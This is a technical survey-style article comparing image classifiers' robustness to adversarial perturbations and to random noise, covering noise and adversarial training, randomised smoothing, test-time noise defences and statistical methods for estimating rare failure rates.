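The likely reason is that the network learned to apply a threshold to each pixel. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. If the network treats everything above 0.5 as ink, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't turn a black pixel into ink or remove a white one. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has no such limit, so it moves about 5% of black and white pixels across the threshold, or about 37 pixels in a 784-pixel image.

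The noise and the largest perturbation within the attacker's budget have the same L2 length, 8.4. The noise caused errors on about 22% of images and PGD on about 11%. So when a network defends against perturbations within a limit on each pixel, random noise that exceeds the limit can cause more errors than an attack that stays within it. A threshold also gives the boundary many corners, so a formula for flat boundaries fails.

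### Does a shared geometry mean a shared cause?

The formula links the error rate under noise to the distance of the nearest error, but it does not explain why either has the value it does. Adversarial examples might exist because the network makes errors under noise, or the network might make errors under noise because the boundary is close. The measurements fit both explanations equally well. Kindermans and Staats suggest that both kinds of error occur because training teaches the network little about images unlike those it has seen. Their noise-training experiment supports this for simple drawings.

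Salvatore and colleagues instead attribute adversarial examples to the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. In a simplified model of CIFAR-10, they calculated the distance from a random image to an ellipsoid that represents one class. Increasing the ellipsoid's dimensions from a few to all 3,072 reduced the distance from about 22 to about 7. This decrease supports their theory, but 7 is still far larger than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Ford and colleagues found around real CIFAR-10 images. The comparison is loose because the simplified model starts from random images, but so far the noise formula predicts the actual distances much better.

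Even where the formula works, random noise and adversarial perturbations can differ greatly in severity. Suppose one CIFAR-10 network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1 and another mislabels 0.01%. With a noisy camera sensor, the second network makes a hundredth as many errors. But an attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.23 against the first network and 0.37 against the second. Spread evenly over the image, even the longer perturbation changes each pixel value by less than two grey levels.

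## Does defending against one kind of perturbation protect against the other?

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier more resistant to random noise, but training on random noise gives much less protection against adversarial perturbations. This is largely because adversarial training lowers the highest loss that any perturbation within a set size limit can cause, and the average loss under noise within the same limit cannot exceed that maximum. Noise training lowers only the average, which can be close to zero while a few perturbations still cause errors.

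### Training on random noise

In noise training, a network sees each training image with fresh random noise added. Goodfellow and colleagues used it as a control for their adversarial training on MNIST. One network trained on images in which every pixel value moved up or down by 0.25 at random, and another on images in which every value moved by a random amount of at most 0.25. They then attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25:

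| Training | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Noise, each value up or down by 0.25 | 86.2% |
| Noise, each value changed by up to 0.25 | 90.4% |
| Adversarial, using the same one-step attack | 17.9% |

The up-or-down noise has the same L2 and L∞ norms as the attack. The network trained on that noise had therefore already seen changes just as large, but they almost never pointed in a harmful direction. Such noise often leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. For a linear classifier with 784 weights of equal size, fewer than one in 10⁴⁵ draws of the noise damage the score at least half as much as the attack does. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search through noisy images for those hardest to classify.

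The 17.9% is too favourable to adversarial training, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and stronger attacks later defeated networks trained this way. One-step training can still protect against random noise. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step attacks had an accuracy of 0.01% under PGD, but kept its correct answers under 88.9% of random perturbations at a scale of 0.1, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary network.

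### Why do studies of noise training disagree?

Ford and colleagues found that noise training moderately improved robustness to small adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It moved the nearest errors further from the images, though adversarial training moved them further still. Sutton and colleagues concluded that noise training hardly changes how many images an attacker can fool and causes a large drop in accuracy. Their results come from CIFAR-10 networks that each separate two classes. The table averages the test results for nine pairs of classes:

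| Noise during training | Equivalent σ | Accuracy | Fooled by an attack of length up to 5 | Average length of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.3% | 90% | 0.91 |
| Up to 0.1 per pixel value | 0.06 | 92.3% | 94% | 0.51 |
| Up to 0.5 per pixel value | 0.29 | 88.6% | 93% | 0.82 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the attacks each team considered. Sutton and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if any attack of length up to 5 worked, which is ten times the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10. If noise training moved the boundary from a distance of 0.2 to 0.4, their count would not change. Ford and colleagues searched only up to a distance of 1, a range in which such a change is easy to see.

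The average attack length in the table is harder to explain, because it fell by almost half with mild noise. Sutton and colleagues observe that attacks got longer as the training noise increased, which is true of the last two rows, but both averages are below the one for networks trained without noise. The boundary may have moved closer, or the attack may have become more efficient. The attack computes the gradient only once, and noise training penalises steep responses, so that gradient may have pointed more directly at the nearest error. Ford and colleagues used PGD with many steps, which depends less on the first gradient.

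The two studies also differ in how much accuracy the networks lost on unaltered images. On ImageNet, training with noise of up to σ = 0.4 lowered the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' network on these images only from 75.9% to 74.2%. They drew a new noise level between zero and the maximum for each image, so the network also trained on images that were almost clean. Sutton and colleagues used noise of nearly constant length, so their networks never trained on a clean image. This difference in training probably explains much of the difference in accuracy loss, although the networks and datasets were also different.

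Even in the more favourable results, many images remain easy to attack. Ford and colleagues trained and tested one CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.1, and for about 40% of the test images it still misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies. If the boundary near such an image is flat, the nearest error is at most 0.31 away, well within the usual attack limit of 0.5. Noise training quickly removes common errors, but an attacker can use the rare ones that remain. Noise training worked much better on the computer-drawn curves of Kindermans and Staats, where the attack was shorter and the training set far larger.

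Reducing errors under noise is itself difficult. Ford and colleagues trained another CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.15 until its accuracy on noisy training images reached 99.9%, but its accuracy on noisy test images was only 77.5%. At σ = 0.25, the test accuracy was 62.2%.

### Is robustness to noise free with adversarial training?

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of the two kinds of training. They trained 229 models using 13 methods, ten architectures and seven datasets, ranging from MNIST to a 50-class version of ImageNet. They measured training time, the gap between results on training and test images, and accuracy both on unaltered images and under four attacks. They also measured probabilistic robustness in two ways, as the average probability that a correctly classified image stays correctly classified under a random perturbation, and as the share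 of images for which that probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 99%.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The random perturbations change each pixel value independently by up to 0.03, which is about the usual adversarial budget of 8/255, or by up to 0.12. The "all images" columns are calculated from the published figures and count as failures all images that the network originally misclassified.

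| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03, correct images | Noise up to 0.03, all images | Noise up to 0.12, correct images | Noise up to 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 93% | 47.1% | 45% |
| Noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 93% | 70.5% | 66% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0% | 98.7% | 89% | 68.3% | 61% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 84% | 94.9% | 80% |
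| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 86% | 95.5% | 82% |

CVaR (conditional value at risk) applies many random perturbations to each image and trains on those with the highest losses. AT-PR runs several PGD attacks on each image and trains on the misclassified input surrounded by the largest region of other misclassified inputs. AT-PR is meant to improve probabilistic robustness, but it is a form of adversarial training.

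Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally provides robustness to random perturbations "for free", but that training on random noise does not provide adversarial robustness. The second claim is very well supported. Noise training left accuracy under AutoAttack at zero in the table and close to zero across the benchmark. CVaR seemed to help, with 33% accuracy under twenty rounds of PGD, but another attack of the same length reduced accuracy to zero. Noise training may still move the decision boundary a little, as Ford and colleagues found, but not far enough for the model to withstand attacks within the usual L∞ budget.

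The claim that PGD training provides noise robustness without drawbacks needs more qualification. PGD training took 30 seconds per pass through the data, ten times as long as noise training, and lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Zhang and colleagues calculated probabilistic robustness only from images that the network had classified correctly, so their measure excludes this loss. They argue that resistance to change is meaningless if the original answer was wrong. That is a sensible definition of robustness, but someone using the network is affected by every error, whatever its cause. When all images are counted, noise training scores about ten points higher than PGD training under the milder noise and about 13 points lower under the stronger noise.

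Noise training was also at a disadvantage in the stronger test because its training noise stayed within roughly the same small range as the attacks. It does much better when the training noise matches the test noise. Ford and colleagues trained a larger CIFAR-10 network on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.075, which is slightly stronger than changes of up to 0.12, and the network correctly classified 90.4% of all noisy test images.

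Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods of training against random perturbations. This is reasonable for a model that needs protection against attacks anyway. But for a model that will encounter only noise of a known strength, training on noise works better when the noise is mild, according to their own figures, and also when it is stronger, according to Ford and colleagues' results.

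Adversarial training also produced a larger gap in accuracy between training and test images than noise training did. For the ResNet-18, the gap under twenty rounds of PGD was 25 points. Under noise of up to 0.03, it was 11.4 points after PGD training and 4.8 after noise training. Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. As the network's weights change, the worst perturbation for an image can change suddenly, which abruptly changes the gradient used in training. Their upper bound on the gap includes an extra term for this effect, which grows with the perturbation budget and is absent for noise training. An upper bound does not establish how large the gap will be, but the measured gaps are consistent with this explanation.

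Adversarial training does not always protect against noise. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network did worse under Gaussian noise than an ordinary network.

### Blur, fog and low contrast

Photographs can also be blurred, foggy or badly lit. Ford and colleagues tested their networks on a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich that applies such corruptions at five levels of severity. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the same architecture after three kinds of training, averaged over the five levels except in the last row:

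| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training, σ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (grain like that of a dim photograph) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | 74.2% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
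| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average over the benchmark | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Low contrast, severest level | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under noise and glass blur but slightly lowered it under defocus and motion blur. Noise training did better than adversarial training on noise and worse on most kinds of blur. Both methods greatly lowered accuracy under fog and low contrast, but averages over the whole benchmark hide these losses.

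A likely reason is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels. A network that has learned to ignore small changes in pixel values may also ignore the faint differences that remain in a washed-out picture. Stronger training noise, with σ up to 0.4, lowered average accuracy under low contrast to 41.5%, which fits this explanation.

Protection against noise can also be very specific to the noise used in training. Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity and tested an ordinary network and one trained with noise. Noise training raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the published version of the same benchmark, which stores the noisy images as compressed JPEG files, it raised average accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%. At the severest level, the noise-trained network scored 57% on uncompressed images and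 10% on compressed ones, although a person can barely see the difference between them.

### Training for the probability of an error

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* tries to improve probabilistic robustness directly. The theory starts from a limit on how often random perturbations can cause errors. A network makes an error only if it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, and the usual training loss is then at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss is never negative, so:

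error rate under noise ≤ average loss under noise / 0.69

An average loss of 0.007 guarantees an error rate of at most about 1%. The paper expresses its bound as a distance between two probability distributions, one concentrated near the original image and the other where the loss is high. When we expand the terms, they cancel and leave the average loss under noise, so raising the bound on probabilistic robustness is the same as noise training.

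The practical method is much closer to adversarial training. It starts from a random image and repeatedly adds a little noise, then takes a gradient step that raises the loss and pulls the image towards the original. The resulting images are mostly near the original and often misclassified. To recover the average under ordinary noise, training would have to give the high-loss images far less weight. That weighting made the network learn almost entirely from the easiest images in each batch, so the method uses a much milder adjustment. In the paper's example setting, an image with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than one with a loss of 0.

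The results for a ResNet-18 were:

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Correct under random perturbations, scale 0.1 | Scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Probabilistic | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 54.5% | 22.5% | 89.3% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 53.6% | 26.7% | 89.1% | 56.2% |
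| CIFAR-100 | Probabilistic | 53.5% | 17.5% | 90.8% | 59.8% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. On CIFAR-10, probabilistic training gained 3.6 points under the larger random perturbations but lost 13.3 points under attack. On CIFAR-100, it did 3.6 points better than TRADES under random perturbations but 9.2 points worse under attack. A network can therefore improve on one test while getting worse on the other, even when both versions use some form of adversarial training.

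The evidence that the weights matter is weaker. Removing them lowered the score at scale 0.2 by 3.1 points for one CIFAR-100 network but made almost no difference for the other, and the tables do not show how much results vary between runs. Adding the weights to one-step training raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 42.6% in one case but left it close to zero in the other three. One-step training can collapse in some runs but not others, so the one improvement may not be due to the weights.

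### A guarantee from majority voting

Randomised smoothing uses noise tolerance to guarantee robustness against attacks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter wrote an influential paper on the method in 2019. The smoothed classifier makes many noisy copies of an image, gives each to an ordinary "base" classifier, and returns the most common answer. If the base classifier gives the most common answer with probability p on these copies, no perturbation with an L2 length below the following radius can change the smoothed classifier's answer:

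certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

This formula is for two classes and requires p to be above one half. It is still safe to use with more classes if all the wrong answers count as one class.

To see why it works, suppose the base classifier answers "cat" for a share p of the noisy copies. If an attacker moves the original image by a vector δ, every noisy copy moves by δ too. The region the base classifier labels "cat" doesn't change, so a smaller share of the moved copies may lie inside it. We need to know how far that share can drop.

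1. The "cat" region contains a share p of the original cloud. In the worst case, it contains as little as possible of the moved cloud.
2. The two clouds are identical Gaussians with different centres. The further a point lies in the direction of δ, the more likely it is under the moved cloud compared with the original one.
3. The worst "cat" region therefore consists of the points that lie least far in the direction of δ. That region is a half-space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
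4. For the half-space to contain a share p of the original cloud, its boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image.
5. After the attack, the centre of the cloud is closer to that boundary by the length of δ, so the share of cats is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
6. This share is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), so "cat" still wins the vote.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the certified radius is about 1.16. After an attack of length 1, the network would still label at least Φ(2.326 − 2), or about 63%, of the noisy copies "cat". The formula for the radius is the same one that predicts the distance to an adversarial example from an error rate under noise. That prediction assumes the network's boundary is flat, but the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape because a flat one is the worst case.

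| Share of copies with the winning answer (p) | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 0.77 | 1.55 |
| 99.99% | 0.93 | 1.86 |

Stronger noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, so p falls. Noise training helps here, even though it gives the base classifier little protection of its own. Without this training, the base classifier will often misclassify the copies, and the smoothed classifier will be inaccurate or have a small certified radius.

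The guarantee is weaker against an attacker who can change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount. An L∞ perturbation of size ε can have an L2 length of up to ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values. An L2 radius of 1.16 therefore covers every change of up to about 5.3 grey levels per pixel value on CIFAR-10, but only 0.8 of a grey level on a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph.

Sutton and colleagues object that defences based on random noise are inefficient in high dimensions, because finding even one nearby error would take exponentially many noisy copies.

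A thousand noisy copies of an image can all receive the right label even if there is an error very close to the image, so this result does not certify the base classifier. Randomised smoothing does not need to find that error, because its guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies. It only has to estimate the share of copies that receive the winning label, and that share is higher when errors are rare. Suppose the base classifier labels almost all noisy copies correctly but makes errors in a tiny pocket 0.1 from the image. An attacker can fool the base classifier with a perturbation of length 0.1, but the pocket has almost no effect on the vote.

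The number of copies needed does not depend on the number of pixels. If 1,000 copies all receive the same answer, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. Sampling limits how large the radius can be relative to σ. A radius of 5 at σ = 0.5 would require an error rate below about 10⁻²³, which no practical number of copies could establish. The inefficiency that Sutton and colleagues describe therefore applies to radii many times larger than σ. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier used on its own.

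### Adding noise at test time without a vote

Some defences add random noise to each image and classify it only once. This is faster than taking a vote over many noisy copies but gives no certified radius, so researchers estimate robustness by running attacks. The noise makes those attacks harder to run properly, because the attacker must choose an altered image before the network draws its noise, and a gradient computed with one draw may be a poor guide to the next.

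The standard solution is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws at each attack step. If the attacker averages K independent gradients, the expected squared error of the average is V/K, where V is the variance of a single gradient. When V is large compared with the average gradient, an attack that uses only a few draws can fail even though a good adversarial perturbation exists.

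Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, built a defence in which gradients vary a great deal. They began with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, froze its weights and inserted small trainable units called adapters before its activation functions. They trained the adapters against attacks while adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to the input. In the final version, a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, processes the noisy image 50 times before classification. The accuracies under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 were:

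| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Original adversarially trained network | 47.0% |
| Noise added at test time, no adapters | 39.0% |
| Adapters trained without noise | 45.5% |
| Adapters trained and tested with noise | 70.0% |
| The same adapters with the noise removed at test time | 37.4% |
| Adapters, noise and filter | 76.1% |

Adding noise to a network that had not learned to handle it made the network less robust. Ye and colleagues also reproduced a 2026 defence by Stalder and colleagues that combines noise with bilateral filtering. The defence scored 59.4% under AutoAttack, with the help of a million extra synthetic training images.

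A score of 76.1% would slightly beat the best model on RobustBench with a much smaller network, but several results suggest that it overstates the network's robustness. Without the filter, accuracy under PGD fell from 74.9% when the attacker averaged 5 noise draws per step to 70.3% with 20 draws and 68.7% with 30. It was still falling at 30 draws, the largest number tested.

Thirty draws may be far too few, judging by how much the gradients vary between draws. Ye and colleagues compared gradients from different noise draws on the same image, using the version without the filter. The average cosine between two gradients was 0.43 for the original network with noise, but only 0.001 with the adapters, which is almost perpendicular. If all the gradients are about equally long, an average over 30 draws has a cosine of only about 0.17 with the true average gradient, and reaching 0.7 would take about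 1,000 draws. This is a rough estimate, and an attack with many steps can make up for some of the error because it draws new noise at every step.

The filter made accuracy much more stable, at 80.5% with 5 draws and 79.7% with 30. This could mean that the full defence is robust, or that the gradients had become less useful to the attacker. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 75.7%, while PGD with exact gradients left it at 79.6% after 20 steps and 78.3% after 100 steps with a different loss. Athalye and colleagues list an attack without gradients beating one with them as a warning sign. Square Attack also used noisy scores, each averaged over 20 predictions, so its result is not a reliable lower limit on accuracy either. Using many more draws per step would test the full defence better.

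A defence that bases each prediction on a single random noise draw also gives an attacker extra chances if the system accepts repeated submissions. If one noise draw in 20 causes an error on an altered image, submitting that image 20 times gives a 64% chance of at least one error. A majority vote over many noisy copies of the image would almost always return the correct answer.

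## Which threats call for a worst-case test, and which for a noise test?

An attacker chooses the input, so even a rare error can be enough to defeat a model. Sensor faults and bad weather are not chosen to exploit a model's weak points, so what matters is how often they cause errors. Advocates of worst-case tests and of noise tests largely agree on both points. They disagree about which situation most models will face and how much a bad worst-case score should count against a model that nobody is likely to attack.

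### The two positions

Security researchers such as Biggio, Carlini and Goodfellow judge a defence by the strongest attack they can build against it. Attackers do not draw their inputs from a fixed distribution, and they can quickly search out errors that random noise would almost never trigger. A low error rate under noise is therefore very weak evidence of security.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) argues for measuring the chance of failure, using the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train such a network to withstand every small change, or to be able to prove it if they did. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell, and knowing that at least one input causes a failure doesn't help much. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep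 Learning* (Zhao, 2025) links worst-case measures to security and probabilistic ones to safety and reliability, and considers worst-case evaluation often unnecessary for large models in benign environments. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) adds that training against the worst case overcompensates for rare events and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

A security researcher could reply that a benign environment can become hostile, and that a noise test doesn't show how a model would perform if it did. PRBench also found that adversarial training usually improves robustness to noise, so an adversarially trained model may do well on both tests.

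A good worst-case score does not guarantee good performance under noise that exceeds the perturbation budget. For example, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues did worse under Gaussian noise than an ordinary network. But Webb and colleagues concede that the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are when there is an effective adversary.

### Tolerating a small failure rate

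Webb and colleagues start from a distribution of inputs, such as all images within a budget of a given photograph, and a score gap s(x), which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The network makes an error when the gap is zero or more, so the measure is:

failure probability = P[s(x) ≥ 0]

A formal proof of robustness requires a failure probability of exactly zero. Webb and colleagues instead accept any probability below a threshold that suits the application.

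Robey and colleagues turn this into a score for a whole test set. They choose a tolerated failure rate ρ and count the images on which the network meets it:

quantile accuracy = share of images with P[f(x + δ) = y] ≥ 1 − ρ

The share of images whose failure rate under noise stays within a tolerated limit can differ greatly from average accuracy under noise. Suppose network A mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of every image, and network B mislabels every noisy copy of one image in a hundred and no others. Both have an average accuracy of 99%. If we tolerate a failure rate of 0.5% per image, A scores 0% and B scores 99%. If we tolerate 2%, A scores 100% and B still scores 99%.

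Robey and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and tested them with noise that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. Their own method, CVaR training ("probabilistic" in the table), concentrates on the random perturbations with the highest losses.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under noise | Quantile accuracy, ρ = 1% | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
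| Noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The probabilistic method has the best quantile accuracy, mainly because it classifies more unaltered images correctly. Of the images each network gets right, about 98% meet the 1% limit after adversarial training and 94% after probabilistic training. The probabilistic network does no better under attack than an ordinary one.

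The reason is geometric. Suppose the boundary is flat and the network's weights are spread over many pixels. If the boundary is about 0.04 from the image, this noise crosses it 1% of the time, but an attacker with the same limit on each pixel value can move the image up to 1.7. Tolerating a 1% failure rate therefore lets the boundary be about 40 times closer than the attacker can reach. Robey and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers and two Gaussian classes. The accuracy lost relative to the most accurate classifier shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any tolerated failure rate above zero, but does not shrink if the rate must be zero. Because the boundary can be so close to the image, probabilistic robustness sacrifices little accuracy in high dimensions but also gives little protection against attacks.

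### Averages that give bad cases more weight

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, suggest that people usually want something between the two extremes. They raise the loss on each noisy copy to a power q before averaging, then take the q-th root:

(average of loss^q)^(1/q)

At q = 1, the measure is the ordinary average loss under noise. As q grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit the measure becomes the worst-case loss. Suppose a network has a loss of 10 on one noisy copy in a thousand and zero on the others. The measure is 0.01 at q = 1, about 5 at q = 10 and 9.3 at q = 100.

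The ranking of three CIFAR-10 networks changed as q increased. Lower losses are better, and the noise changed each pixel value by up to 0.03:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

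At q = 1, the adversarially trained network performs worst of the three, but it overtakes the ordinary network by q = 10 and the noise-trained one by q = 100. Plain random sampling would have missed much of this because it rarely reaches the high losses that dominate the average. With 500 random draws, the estimate for the ordinary network at q = 1,000 was only 1.216. Rice and colleagues got 4.991 with a sampler that follows the gradient towards higher losses while moving partly at random.

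The drawback is that q has no obvious meaning outside the formula. A safety engineer can judge one failure in 10,000 acceptable, but has no similar basis for choosing q = 100 over q = 50. Robey and colleagues make this criticism and present the tolerated failure rate as easier to interpret.

### When nobody knows the noise distribution

A failure rate depends on the distribution of the noise, and testers often choose a Gaussian or uniform distribution without evidence that the real noise resembles it. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a set of possible distributions and reports the lowest accuracy that any of them produces. This accuracy can't be lower than robust accuracy at the same budget. The two are equal if the set includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, because one of them can always produce the worst perturbation.

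To search for the worst distribution, Wang and colleagues use mixtures of Gaussians and train a small network to adjust them until they cause as many errors as possible. They generate the noise at a low resolution and enlarge it to fit the image. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, counting only images that it originally classified correctly:

| Perturbation | Budget 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
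|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71% | 99.30% | 97.26% |
| Worst distribution found, the same for all images | 97.51% | 91.10% | 73.25% |
| Worst found, may depend on the class | 95.57% | 86.51% | 64.88% |
| Worst found, may depend on the image | 98.67% | 95.01% | 84.17% |
| Ten-step PGD | 34.91% | 6.33% | 0.05% |

At 16/255, the worst distribution found causes errors on about 35% of noisy copies, compared with 2.7% for uniform noise, so a test with uniform noise alone would miss more than nine in ten of these errors. Letting the distribution depend on the image gives it more freedom, so the lowest accuracy should not rise. The measured accuracy rose from 73.25% to 84.17%, which shows that the search did not find the true minimum. Wang and colleagues describe their estimates as conservative, and these estimates are lower than those for fixed noise. But they are still upper bounds on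 the quantity the paper defines, just as accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

The learned distribution is also tuned to the classifier, so it is not random noise in the ordinary sense. A real sensor has no tendency to produce the patterns that a particular network handles worst. The result is most useful to someone who can restrict the set to distributions the sensor could plausibly produce.

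In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) offer a simpler measure that needs no access to the network's internals. They repeatedly add Gaussian noise to a whole data set and find the 95th percentile of the average error across repetitions. They divide this value by the error without noise and plot the ratio against the noise level.

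Dividing by the original error can mislead. Levene and Harris rank MNIST as the least robust of their five data sets. The limit for an MNIST network reached twice its original error at a noise level of about 0.15 times each pixel's usual variation, while the limit for a heart disease network had not quite doubled at a level of 1. But the MNIST network's doubled error was about 0.03, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, while the heart disease network had an error of 0.11 without noise. The limit also applies to an average over all the data, so a few inputs that fail every time could go unnoticed.

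### What can a noise test establish?

If a network mislabels a share p of the noisy copies of an image, the probability that N independent copies all receive the correct label is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. A test with no errors in N draws therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/N. If we also assume a flat boundary, the formula that converts error rates into distances gives a minimum distance to it:

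| Draws without an error | Error rate is below | Minimum distance to a flat boundary | The same distance at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1.9σ | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.7σ | 0.27 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 4.5σ | 0.45 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 5.8σ | 0.58 |

On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of about 55σ. If the model answers correctly on a million draws of that length and its decision boundary is flat, the boundary is at least 4.5σ away. At σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.45, which is too small to rule out an attack within the usual L2 budget of 0.5. A thousand times as many draws would add only 0.13. Stronger noise gives a larger distance but relies on the boundary staying flat further out. Without assuming flatness, no number of draws gives a minimum distance.

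A noise test is much better suited to checking a tolerated failure rate. About 300 correct answers with no errors are enough to show that an image's error rate is below 1%. With fewer samples, images that exceed the limit can pass too easily. Robey and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per image to measure average accuracy. If they also used 100 copies for quantile accuracy and allowed one error, an image with a true error rate of 2% would have a 40% chance of passing the 1% limit.

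Testers can also spread their draws over many images. If a network correctly labels one noisy copy of each of 10,000 randomly chosen images, its average error rate is probably below 0.03%. This could mean that every image fails at most once in 3,000 draws, or that three images in every 10,000 always fail.

### Estimating rare errors

Rare-event estimation needs far fewer draws to measure very low failure rates. Webb and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of fairly likely ones:

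1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the image and compute the score gap for each.
2. Find the gap that the worst tenth of the copies reach, and discard the other copies.
3. Duplicate the survivors until there are 10,000 copies again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its gap back below the one from step 2 or takes the copy outside the allowed noise.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the required gap reaches zero, where the errors begin.

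Each round multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth. If the process takes eight full rounds and 30% of the final copies are errors, the failure probability is about 0.1⁸ × 0.3, or three in a billion. Plain sampling would need over 300 million draws on average to see one error, and about a hundred times as many to measure the rate well. With 1,000 steps per copy, splitting would need about 80 million evaluations of the network.

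Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already checked 500 cases, each with a given rule and range of inputs, and shown that the network could break the rule in 172 of them. Ten billion plain random samples per case missed eight of the rarest failures. Splitting found a failure in all 172 cases and in none of the other 328, and a typical run took three seconds instead of three minutes. The method also worked on a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, where its estimates agreed with plain sampling whenever errors were common enough to compare.

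In another experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked the failure probability of an MNIST network as it trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. For changes of up to 0.3, the probability began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. They could estimate probabilities down to about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. For Gaussian noise and a flat boundary, a probability that low would put the boundary about 22σ away, compared with 4.5σ for the lowest probability a million plain draws could measure.

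Splitting only partly solves the problem. It relies on the score gap growing as a noisy copy gets closer to an error, so it can miss a narrow pocket of errors if the gap doesn't grow in the area around it. It also needs enough random steps for the duplicated copies to spread out again, and CIFAR-10 needed more steps than MNIST. Finding an error proves that one exists, but a search that finds none still gives only a statistical estimate.

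### A road-sign classifier

For example, a manufacturer might have a classifier that reads road signs from 32 × 32 pixel colour images. The manufacturer measures the camera's noise at night, finds σ = 0.05, and sets a limit of one misreading caused by noise per 100,000 images. The right test adds noise with the measured distribution to a representative collection of sign photographs. About 300,000 draws without an error would show that the classifier meets the limit.

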